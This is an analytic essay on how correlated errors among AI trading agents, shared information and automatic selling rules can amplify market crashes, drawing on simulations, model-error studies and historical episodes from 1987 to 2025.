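Suppose a share is worth $100 and a thousand traders each estimate its value. One says $97 and another $104. If their mistakes are unrelated, the high estimates offset the low ones and the average is very close to $100. Now suppose they have all read a company report that overstates profits, which adds $5 to every estimate. Their separate mistakes still offset one another, but the average is now near $105, and adding another thousand traders who have read the same report will not bring it down.

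Two quantities put this into symbols. The variance, σ², measures how widely one agent's errors scatter. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely two agents' errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. To get the variance of the average error of *N* agents, add *N* variances of σ² each and *N*(*N* − 1) pair terms of ρσ² each, then divide by *N*²:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

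The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as more agents join. The second does not contain *N*, so the total cannot fall below it however many agents there are.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven language models made trading decisions. A single model's errors had a variance of 0.021 on the study's scale. Averaging across models could lower that variance only to a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' errors.

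| Agents | Variance of the average, independent errors | Variance of the average, ρ = 0.48 | Effective number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0112 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0101 | 2.08 |

Going from 10 agents to 1,000 cuts the variance a hundredfold if the errors are independent, but only by about a tenth if they are correlated. The last column gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable, which is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.1. A thousand of these agents average out their errors no better than two independent ones would. (Ross and colleagues checked the curve only for groups of two to eight models, so the figure for 1,000 comes from the formula.)

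Agents' errors add up in a market, whereas a forecast can average them. Suppose each agent typically buys or sells one contract too many. If 1,000 agents err independently, their mistakes mostly offset each other and typically leave a surplus of about 32 contracts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.48, the surplus is about 690. With 10,000 agents, the surpluses would be 100 and about 6,900. Other traders must take the other side of that surplus, and in the 2010 flash crash there were soon too few buyers to do so.

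The formulas use one average correlation, measured under one set of conditions, but agents that differ on a quiet day may act alike in a panic. The formulas also ignore constant bias. If every agent always overvalued a share by exactly 5%, the errors would have no variance, but the price would still be wrong.

Variance also doesn't measure how often all the models fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. A crash depends on this kind of unanimous failure, because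 a mistaken seller does little damage while others are still willing to buy.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Agents can make the same mistake even when they run on different companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses. On a larger leaderboard with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

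Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation (a typical gap between models) also increased this agreement, by about 1.4 points on the larger leaderboard and about 5.5 on the smaller, where it had more effect than sharing a company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so they measured how much agreement exceeded chance and divided that by the maximum possible excess.

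Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts every model, and if the official answer is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong on that question. As models improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of their recorded errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more overlap on harder questions, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but that check doesn't rule out faulty answer keys.

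Another possible explanation is preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which companies usually adjust a model to favour the answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. The likely reason is that copies that used to give varied answers now converge on the same one. The questions were about popular misconceptions, on which models trained on similar text may be unusually alike, so the correlations would probably be lower on other subjects. The increase is more reliable than the levels because both versions answered the same questions.

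Begin and colleagues also let copies of one model bet against each other on the answers. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were each equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.5 independent forecasters, close to the formula's prediction. None was more accurate than one agent working alone.

Ross and colleagues tested the idea in a setting closer to trading. They gave seven models 64 invented scenarios that varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, its recent trend and volatility, and analysts' views. They averaged five responses per scenario. They then removed the part of each model's decisions that they could predict from the price gap alone, because buying an underpriced share or selling an overpriced one corrects the price. The variance of 0.021 in the table is for the remainder, which they called "non-corrective".

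Among the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, those with higher capability scores had more closely correlated remainders, whether the score came from an exam-style test or a public ranking based on users' votes. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation.

That conclusion is stronger than their data support. Every model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data, and a standard significance test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the evidence. The finding on providers is weaker still. The study's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues, who studied far more models, did detect an effect of provider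 on both leaderboards.

The remainder also need not be a mistake, since two models that both sell when a price has been falling may both have good reason to. Averaging five responses removes much of the randomness in a model's choices, so the correlation between two live agents deciding once each would probably be lower than 0.48. None of the seven models was among the strongest available by late 2026. If correlation keeps rising with capability, today's best models would be more alike than these, but results from older models can't confirm that.

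### What happened in the simulated market

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share to see how similar traders affect its price. The share's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Some participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The others were AI agents, all running the same model in any one simulation. A market maker quoted prices for buying and selling, and the price moved with the balance of purchases and sales.

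Replacing noise traders with AI traders made the market steadily more accurate. Tracking error, the average distance between price and true value, fell for all three models tested. When AI traders made up the whole market apart from the market maker, the error depended on how forcefully each model traded against a wrong price. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and true value and had an error of about 1.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest of the three on general capability, was the most cautious and had an error of about 2.1.

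Agreement helped here because the agents' shared belief was true. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a thousand agents that all buy will correct the price faster than a thousand that disagree.

The test was easy, though. The agents received a slightly noisy signal of the share's true value, which no real trader gets, and their competition was random. Ross and colleagues also report that AI participation amplified peak instability even as it improved the average. The peaks matter more for flash-crash risk, because a market can be accurate all day except during a four-minute crash.

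### When every agent reads the same false story

The third experiment varied the market commentary that the agents read. Each agent received eight pieces in every round. In the neutral version, these were generic and pointed in different directions. In the misleading version, all eight claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

With neutral commentary, AI traders tracked the true value better than noise traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price towards that value. With misleading commentary, the error grew with the share of AI traders. When they had replaced all the noise traders, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Only 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's orders pushed the price towards its true value, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so less often than chance, at 42%.

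An agent that relied on the commentary would value a share worth $100 at $77 to $80. If the price was $90, the agent would sell when it should have bought. Since all the agents read the same commentary, only traders acting at random were left to profit by buying from them.

The result is stronger evidence about how agents follow instructions than about how they respond to rumours. The agents were explicitly told to use the lower figure, had eight sources that never contradicted each other, and had no way of checking. A person in that position might well have done the same. The commentary also never stopped, so the price stayed wrong instead of rebounding as it does in a flash crash. The price rule divided total orders by the number of agents, so the simulation could test a rising *share* of AI traders but not the growing pressure from a rising number of them.

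Song (2026), in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, isolated the effect of shared reading without any false story. Many agents use retrieval, meaning they look up documents before they decide. Song's agents traded cryptocurrency on the same recorded prices and could not communicate. Song varied only the fraction of retrieved documents that the agents had in common. As that fraction rose from zero to one, the correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the formula for the effective number, this lowers the ceiling from 25 independent agents to about 2.4. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, and the average agent's profits did not consistently improve.

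Nobody told Song's agents to sell, so this is cleaner evidence that shared documents alone can align behaviour. But the experiment used recorded prices, which could not respond to the agents' trades, so it measured how similar the agents became and could not show how that similarity would have affected a live market.

### The false tweet of 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Users retweeted the message about 4,000 times, according to *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (ABC News, 2013). Newsday (2013) reported that the Dow dropped 143.5 points, almost 1%, and that S&P 500 companies briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The plunge lasted about three minutes. Oil prices also fell, and yields on US government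 bonds dipped as traders moved money into safer assets. The AP announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false (Associated Press, 2013), and prices recovered.

A little less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had warned about hackers posting fake news on a major media site and bots retweeting it (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*).

Some traders blamed automatic trading. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the selling began with a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Such a program could not judge whether the story was plausible. It checked only for certain words from trusted accounts, and the hackers had got into one of those accounts.

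It is less clear how many programs made this mistake. Programmers and traders told Rogow that a fairly small firm could have driven the fall, and two weeks later regulators had not identified the firm or firms involved. If dozens of programs read the tweet and sold, they made a correlated error. If one program read it and the rest sold because the price was falling, most of the drop was herding. Both would look almost the same on a price chart. According to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of the episode, the speed of events and the secrecy of trading programs make it hard to establish the cause.

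Either way, one wrong input moved shares, oil and bonds within minutes, and software from different suppliers would not have prevented this if it all relied on the same account. Shared information can synchronise a recovery as well as a fall. The denial also reached everyone quickly, which may explain why the 2013 drop was so brief. In contrast, the simulated agents, whose commentary never changed, kept the price wrong.

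An agent built on a modern language model could do better than a keyword search, because it might notice that no other news organisation was reporting an explosion, and wait. But waiting costs money if the story is true, so firms that compete on speed have a reason to sell first and check afterwards. Even agents that check first will gain little independence if they all consult the same few sites.

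### What a mix of providers can reduce

Similar models and shared information both produce correlated errors, but they respond differently to diversity. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues split each agent's remainder into a part that it shares with agents from the same model family, a part that it shares with every agent in the market, and a part of its own. If families are independent of each other, then in a very large population divided equally among *K* of them, the variance of the average error is roughly

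(family part)/*K* + (part shared by everyone).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on an ordinary day the family part is 0.3 and the part shared by everyone is 0.2. A convincing false story then raises the part shared by everyone tenfold, to 2.

| Model families with equal shares | Ordinary day | During the false story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 2.075 |
| Very many | 0.20 | 2.00 |

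Using four model families instead of one cuts the variance by 45% on the ordinary day but by only 10% during the false story. A mix of providers can reduce errors that come from similar models, but not errors that come from agents reading the same information. It therefore helps least in an emergency like the one in 2013.

Shared information here includes shared circumstances, even if the agents read nothing in common. In the simulated market, correlation across families came mainly from all the agents starting with the same portfolio. They ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and had to change course together. Real investors hold different portfolios, but many face the same borrowing limits or follow the same index.

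The formula also overstates the benefit of diversity, because model families are not independent. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models of different families. On those questions, switching from one family to many would therefore raise the effective number of independent forecasters from at most about 1.5 to at most about 2.5, even in a market with dozens of suppliers. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) estimates that the effective number for AI financial advice is about 2.0 with today's consumer market shares and 3.5 even with perfect provider diversity.

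A lower correlation may not even mean fewer joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of false claims, the fraction that both accept is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the second model, chosen for being different, wrongly accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate rises to about 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

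Real models behaved much like this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using two methods of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. Under one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under the other, the correlation also fell, but that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Replacing an accurate model with a different but less accurate one may increase the errors it was meant to reduce.

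Other kinds of variety may be cheaper. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Song's result suggests that varying what agents read could also help. Both methods could work within one firm, but rival firms might still choose the same roles and reading material.

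### Why firms may still choose the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms may choose monoculture even when it harms them. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both.

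When two firms choose from the same candidates using the same algorithm, the second to choose must take the next name on a shared ranking, including any errors it contains. If the firms use their own evaluators instead, the second firm has an independent ranking, whose top remaining name tends to be better than the runner-up on an equally accurate shared ranking. When the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the evaluators, the two firms together gain more from independent rankings than from the extra accuracy. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

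The harm can arise without a shock or bad news, even when the algorithm is better than what it replaced. The proof relies on two conditions about ranking errors, which several standard models satisfy. Because it concerns hiring, it can't show how large the loss would be in a financial market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Welfare in these models is an average over many decisions, so a small loss doesn't rule out a rare disaster, such as a crash that comes once in several years.

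In markets, unlike in hiring, a trader who does the same as everybody else gets a worse price, so being different can be profitable, which might correct the problem. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. A strong model can profit by spotting which side weaker players favour and choosing the other, but if too many strong players do so, the side they choose becomes the crowded one.

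Chong and colleagues calculated the share of strong players at which their advantage should disappear. For example, weaker players might choose their favoured side 60% of the time, while strong players choose the opposite side 80% of the time. The weaker players then lean towards their side by 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the strong players lean the other way by 80 − 20 = 60 points. The two groups balance when strong players make up 20/(20 + 60), or a quarter, of the population. Above that share, strong players who keep acting alike lose to the weaker ones.

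In a trial with 11 agents, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small and uncertain advantage over copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker model. The researchers then gave each agent a private random number that it could use to choose differently from the others. Few of the agents' choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return. The trial tested only 11 agents and one pair of models, so it is a first indication at most, but it fits the broader finding that copies of a model are bad at acting differently from each other.

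Losses of this kind would give a trading firm a reason to switch models. In the minority game, crowding causes losses in every round, but in a financial market it may not. A firm that uses the same excellent model as its competitors can make money for years, then lose heavily on the one afternoon when they all sell together. Its managers may judge the model by the profitable years and see no reason to switch.

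No one knows how similar the AI agents already trading in live markets are. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, compared share-price predictions by eight models from the United States, Europe and China and found them positively correlated. However, the study did not measure accuracy, and accurate forecasts of the same price should also be correlated to some extent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, reports mixed evidence from laboratories, including experiments in which AI traders herded less than people. None of the studies it reviewed had applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets. An exchange could calculate such a measure from its account records, much as Kirilenko and colleagues did for the traders of 2010. It would also have to know which model placed each order to tell whether similar models caused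 the herding.

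## How automatic selling rules feed a fall

Traders can cause a crash together without misreading any news. A pension fund may follow a rule to sell shares as they lose value, and an exchange may sell a borrower's holdings once they no longer cover the loan. Each sale lowers the price a little, which can trigger the same rule again or somebody else's. Because these rules respond to price, they create a more direct loop than the selling program of 2010, which responded to trading volume.

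### The arithmetic of the loop

Let *k* be the ratio of each further fall in price to the fall that triggered it. If a 1% drop triggers sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, *k* is 0.5. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2%. The table shows the rounds of selling that follow for two values of *k*.

| Round of selling | Added fall, *k* = 0.5 | Total | Added fall, *k* = 0.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
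| The news itself | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1.28% | 4.88% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 3.75% | 1.02% | 5.90% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 3.998% | 0.21% | 9.14% |
| Limit | | 4% | | 10% |

The limit has a simple formula. The whole fall, *F*, consists of the original shock plus the part that the rules add, which is *k* times *F*. So *F* = shock + *kF*, and therefore

*F* = shock × 1/(1 − *k*).

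The multiplier 1/(1 − *k*) is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the fall about an eighth larger, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. When *k* reaches 1, each round is as large as the one before and the sum has no limit, so the formula no longer gives the size of the fall. A real fall still ends, because the automatic sellers run out of things to sell, bargain hunters start buying or the exchange halts trading.

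*k* is the amount the rules sell for each 1% fall, multiplied by how far each dollar of selling lowers the price. Suppose a 1% fall triggers $2 billion of sales and each $1 billion lowers the price by 0.25%. Then *k* is 0.5. If half the buyers leave, so that each $1 billion lowers the price by 0.5%, *k* rises to 1. The loop, which doubled a shock when *k* was 0.5, now has no natural stopping point, even though the rules and portfolios have not changed.

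### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

In the 1980s many large investors limited their losses with portfolio insurance, a formula that moved money out of shares as prices fell. Suppose an investor has $100 and never wants to have less than $80. The formula puts three times the $20 cushion, or $60, into shares and keeps $40 in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the investor has $54 in shares and $94 in total. The cushion is now $14, which allows only $42 in shares, so the investor must sell $12 worth, more than a fifth of the remaining shares.

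Saurabh Kohli notes that formulas of this kind governed $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987. The presidential task force that investigated the crash used a similar rule of thumb that a 10% fall called for selling 20% of the shares. Prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under that rule, the insured funds should have sold at least $12 billion by the weekend, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday 19 October they sold roughly $6 billion more, and the Dow fell 22.6%.

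With $60 billion under the formulas, the rule of thumb implies about $1.2 billion of sales for every 1% fall. The value of *k* depends on how far those sales moved the market. Nobody can isolate that effect, because other investors were selling too. Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland argued in 1990 that the impact was large because buyers could not tell formula-driven sales from sales by people with private bad news. But share prices also fell steeply in countries that had little portfolio insurance. The formulas very probably deepened the US fall, but they cannot explain all of it. The fall was also not a flash crash, since the Dow took about two years to regain its earlier peak.

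### The quantitative funds, August 2007

A selling loop can also occur while the overall market hardly moves. In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares by statistical formula suffered heavy losses. These funds bought shares that their formulas rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive by selling borrowed shares, which they would later have to buy back. Many used similar formulas and so held similar positions, often with a lot of borrowed money.

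Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. It would have had to sell the shares it owned and buy back the ones it had bet against. Both trades moved prices against every fund with the same positions. As those funds lost money, they came closer to their borrowing limits and had to close positions too.

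To test this, Khandani and Lo calculated the returns of a simple strategy that bought recent losers and bet against recent winners. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. A fund that borrowed enough to quadruple those returns would have lost about 27% in the first three days. The quick rebound suggests that forced trades moved the prices, rather than news about the companies. This is an inference from returns, because outsiders could not see what the funds held.

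The episode combined two causes. The funds' similar formulas determined which shares were affected, and borrowing limits forced the funds to trade at the same time. Someone watching only a broad index would have missed most of the disruption, because the funds were buying some shares while selling others.

### Forced liquidation in crypto, October 2025

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 is the best recent test of the loop, because one of the exchanges involved publishes every trade. Much of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Traders can hold far more of them than they could pay for. Someone who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses the entire stake if the price falls by roughly 10% (Chitra, *Autodeleveraging*, 2025). *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, a 2026 study from the Bank for International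 Settlements, reports that some platforms lend up to 150 times the stake. At that level, a fall of 0.67% wipes out the stake. Most platforms do not promise a warning, and their software sells the position automatically when the stake gets too small.

Sharp falls are common in this market. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) identified 66 crash-like events in one bitcoin contract between June 2020 and December 2024. In 43 of them, the price soon regained at least half of its loss.

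A social media post by President Trump at 20:50 UTC, threatening China with 100% tariffs, triggered the October 2025 crash. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from the day's high of $122,574 to a low of $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that exchanges forcibly closed, or liquidated, more than $19 billion of positions in about 24 hours. Galaxy is an investment firm that discloses a financial interest in two of the exchanges. The data company Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion over 14 hours, with 70% of it in the 40 minutes that began at 20:50. The totals are uncertain partly because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. Proof of Talk reports that the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute treated $19 billion as a minimum for this reason.

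Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, measured *k* for this crash from the public records of Hyperliquid, a large exchange for perpetual futures. In the half hour after the post, each 1% fall in the price forced about $59 million of sales into the order book, and selling on that scale lowered the price by about 0.2%, so *k* was about 0.2 and the multiplier about 1.24. A separate calculation compared the $644 million of forced sales in that half hour with the total of $733 million over the next 15.7 hours, which gives a multiplier of 1.14 and a *k* of 0.12. The first method did not put *k* above 0.2 at any stage of the crash.

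These figures look too small for a record crash, and they probably understate the loop. The 1.14 figure counts everything sold in the first half hour as the original shock, although some of those sales must have triggered others within minutes. Garcia Seuma also measured only the loop inside Hyperliquid. A forced sale there lowers the price on other exchanges, whose own rules then trigger more sales, and nobody has measured that wider loop.

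Hyperliquid also had a backstop that took over losing positions and kept them off the order book, absorbing 63% of the forced selling. In the worst minute, at 21:19 UTC, the exchange had to close $641 million of positions, and the backstop took $576 million of them. Without the backstop, about 2.7 times as much forced selling would have reached the order book for each 1% fall in price. That would put *k* near 0.5, even if each dollar of sales had moved the price no further than it did. Garcia Seuma predicts that *k* was higher on exchanges without such a backstop, which similar records from other exchanges could confirm or refute.

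Even when *k* is low, a crash can be deep if the shock is large and buyers are scarce. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that the volume of bitcoin orders waiting at the best prices shrank by more than 90% on key exchanges that day. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, some observers accused market makers of abandoning their responsibilities, while others saw ordinary caution by firms with no duty to stay in the market. The same argument followed the crash of 2010.

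Falling collateral values created a further loop on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Traders there had borrowed against USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar. It fell to 65 cents on Binance while trading at about a dollar on most other exchanges. As the collateral lost value, Binance automatically closed more positions. But USDe reached its low after 21:42, when the main fall in bitcoin was over. According to Cryptonewz (2026), Binance attributed the crash mainly to the tariff news, heavy borrowing and the disappearance of buyers, and said that about 75% of liquidations came before the price distortions on its exchange. Binance has an obvious interest in that account, but Galaxy's timeline also puts the collapse of USDe after the main fall.

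When positions were losing too much for anyone to take over, several exchanges used auto-deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the amount Hyperliquid closed this way on 10 October at about $2.05 billion. Auto-deleveraging avoids another sale on the order book, but it can hurt the firms that supply liquidity. Many had paired a bet on rising prices with a bet on falling prices. Exchanges closed one bet and left the firms exposed on the other, according to a report by the exchange BitMEX, summarised by The Defiant.

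Automation was therefore central to the crash, but the automation was simple. Hyperliquid's published liquidation and auto-deleveraging rules are deterministic, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains, so anyone with the same data could work out which positions the exchange would close. Galaxy and Garcia Seuma both explain the crash without attributing any part of it to AI agents. Some of the traders who lost their positions may have been using AI agents, which trading records wouldn't show because they identify accounts and not the software behind them, but there is no good evidence that agents influenced the outcome. Once the exchange had taken over an agent's position, the agent's judgement would have made no difference.

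### A simulation of AI wealth agents

Kohli's simulation, dated October 2026, applies these ideas to AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings. Each simulated client has an agent that forms views about 20 large US companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk daily and trades. Half of the agents cut their shareholdings when recent volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve their holdings once the client has lost 15% from a previous peak. An agent revises its choice of shares only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves, and it then makes the whole trade at once.

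Kohli built the price histories from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 days. The agents' trades then push prices away from these histories. The push grows with the square root of the outstanding imbalance between buying and selling, so four times the imbalance moves the price twice as far. Traders have measured this pattern in real markets. Because no such layer of agents exists at scale yet, Kohli assumed the agents' share of the market and varied it from 1% to 15%.

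The estimate of about two effective decision-makers comes from three other inputs. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and with the other providers' shares this gives a 0.66 chance that two random clients use the same one. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the client's own circumstances and 60% from the AI model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers, a figure taken from Ross and colleagues' correlation floor. The average correlation between two clients' views is then

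0.6 × [0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66] ≈ 0.49,

and 1/0.49 is about 2.0. The weakest input is the provider's share, because people use chatbots for many things besides investment advice.

Kohli measured damage by how far the agents' own trades moved the index over five days in the worst 1% of cases. In those cases, the agents lowered the index by 0.62% if they held 1% of the market, by 1.41% if they held 5% and by 2.16% if they held 15%. Day-to-day volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would not have noticed the agents' effect.

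Kohli then gave the same views to an older kind of automated adviser, which reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times those of the older advisers, depending on market share. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the AI agents' losses could be almost the same as the older advisers' or well over double.

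Kohli also replayed real crises with the agents added. In the 2020 crash, the 20 shares lost 39.7% from peak to trough. With agents holding 10% of the market, the fall was 8.58 percentage points deeper, at about 48%. In the 2008 replay, the agents made the low slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying back before prices hit bottom. The danger is therefore greatest in fast falls. These replays probably misjudge the effect somewhat, since the real 2020 prices already reflect sales by funds with similar volatility rules, and other investors might have behaved differently in a market full of agents.

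### Shared rules or shared models?

Kohli found that the automation around AI models drove the worst falls in the index: daily risk checks that respond to the same volatility, sudden cuts after losses, immediate trading, and clients who all consult their agents after a bad day. Concentration on a few models did not increase market-wide selling. When he varied the number and size of providers, the worst falls stayed about the same or became slightly smaller.

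This is because an AI model in this simulation mostly affects which shares an agent prefers. If every agent prefers a software company to a bank, they buy shares in the first and sell shares in the second, which moves both prices but barely moves the index. Agents with a volatility rule sell both, and they do so at about the same time. Concentration still did damage by crowding clients into the same shares, much as the quantitative funds had crowded together in 2007.

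The finding that concentration can make market-wide falls smaller depends on the square-root law. Suppose the risk rules sell one unit of each of two shares, and a price moves by the square root of the total imbalance. With no other trades, each price falls by 1. But suppose shared opinions have already produced four units of net buying in one share and four of net selling in the other, moving their prices by +2 and −2. The same sales change the imbalances to +3 and −5 and the total price moves to about +1.73 and −2.24, so the sales lower the prices by an average of only about 0.25. When Kohli made price moves proportional to the imbalance instead, most of this benefit disappeared, although the estimates are imprecise enough for chance to explain the difference.

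Ross and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that correlated models are the main danger, but their simulated market contained only one share. Agents that disliked it could not switch to another, so a shared negative opinion led directly to net selling. Kohli's agents could choose from 20 shares. The client's risk tolerance determined how much they held in shares overall, and their AI views only tilted the portfolio slightly around that level. Real agents fall somewhere between these designs. On an ordinary day they might swap one share for another, but a frightening story could lead them to get out of shares altogether, and that response would act like a selling rule.

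In Kohli's test of false information, concentration mattered when the error affected a single provider. He made agents too pessimistic for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected only the largest provider, which had about 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% whether or not the market was concentrated.

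The simulation also assumes that models are as similar in a panic as on a quiet day. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, dispute this. They separate an agent's forecast from its representation, the internal summary of the market on which the forecast depends. Two agents with similar representations can still produce different forecasts on normal days by giving different weights to the same features. In their draft, Qiu and Han hypothesize that under stress the similar representations leave less room for forecasts to differ, so the agents sell together. If they are right, a correlation measured in calm conditions, such as the 0.48 that Kohli borrowed, is too low for a panic.

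Kohli's choice of rules also helped produce the result. His agents are not language models, and he decided in advance how many of them would sell in response to volatility or losses. Since he gave most of them a selling rule, it is unsurprising that selling rules mattered. The small additional effect of concentration is more informative.

Kohli's simulation also showed less of a chain reaction than the 1987 comparison suggests. He proved the 1/(1 − *k*) formula for a simplified market, but in the full simulation *k* was small. It was only 0.06 in a version where every agent had a selling rule, agents held 20% of the market and price moves were proportional to the imbalance. Most of the damage came from many agents responding at once to the same outside shock, and little of it came from agents responding to each other's sales. The exception was a test in which liquidity fell more sharply under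 stress. In one of its three runs, the agents' effect on prices grew without limit, as the formula predicts when *k* reaches 1.

These findings come from one simulation by one independent author. Kohli published the code and raw results, so others can check them, but nobody can yet compare the results with real trades by such agents. The model also leaves out investors who would anticipate the agents' selling and either sell first or buy after prices fall.

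### When the AI model supplies the rule

Shared rules and shared models differ less if agents decide for themselves when to sell. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena showed three language models a series of market situations and recorded how often each one bought, sold or held. Nobody told the models to sell when prices fell, but one of them, DeepSeek's v4-flash, did so if its position was already losing money. After a 6% fall in five minutes, it sold in 89% of such cases.

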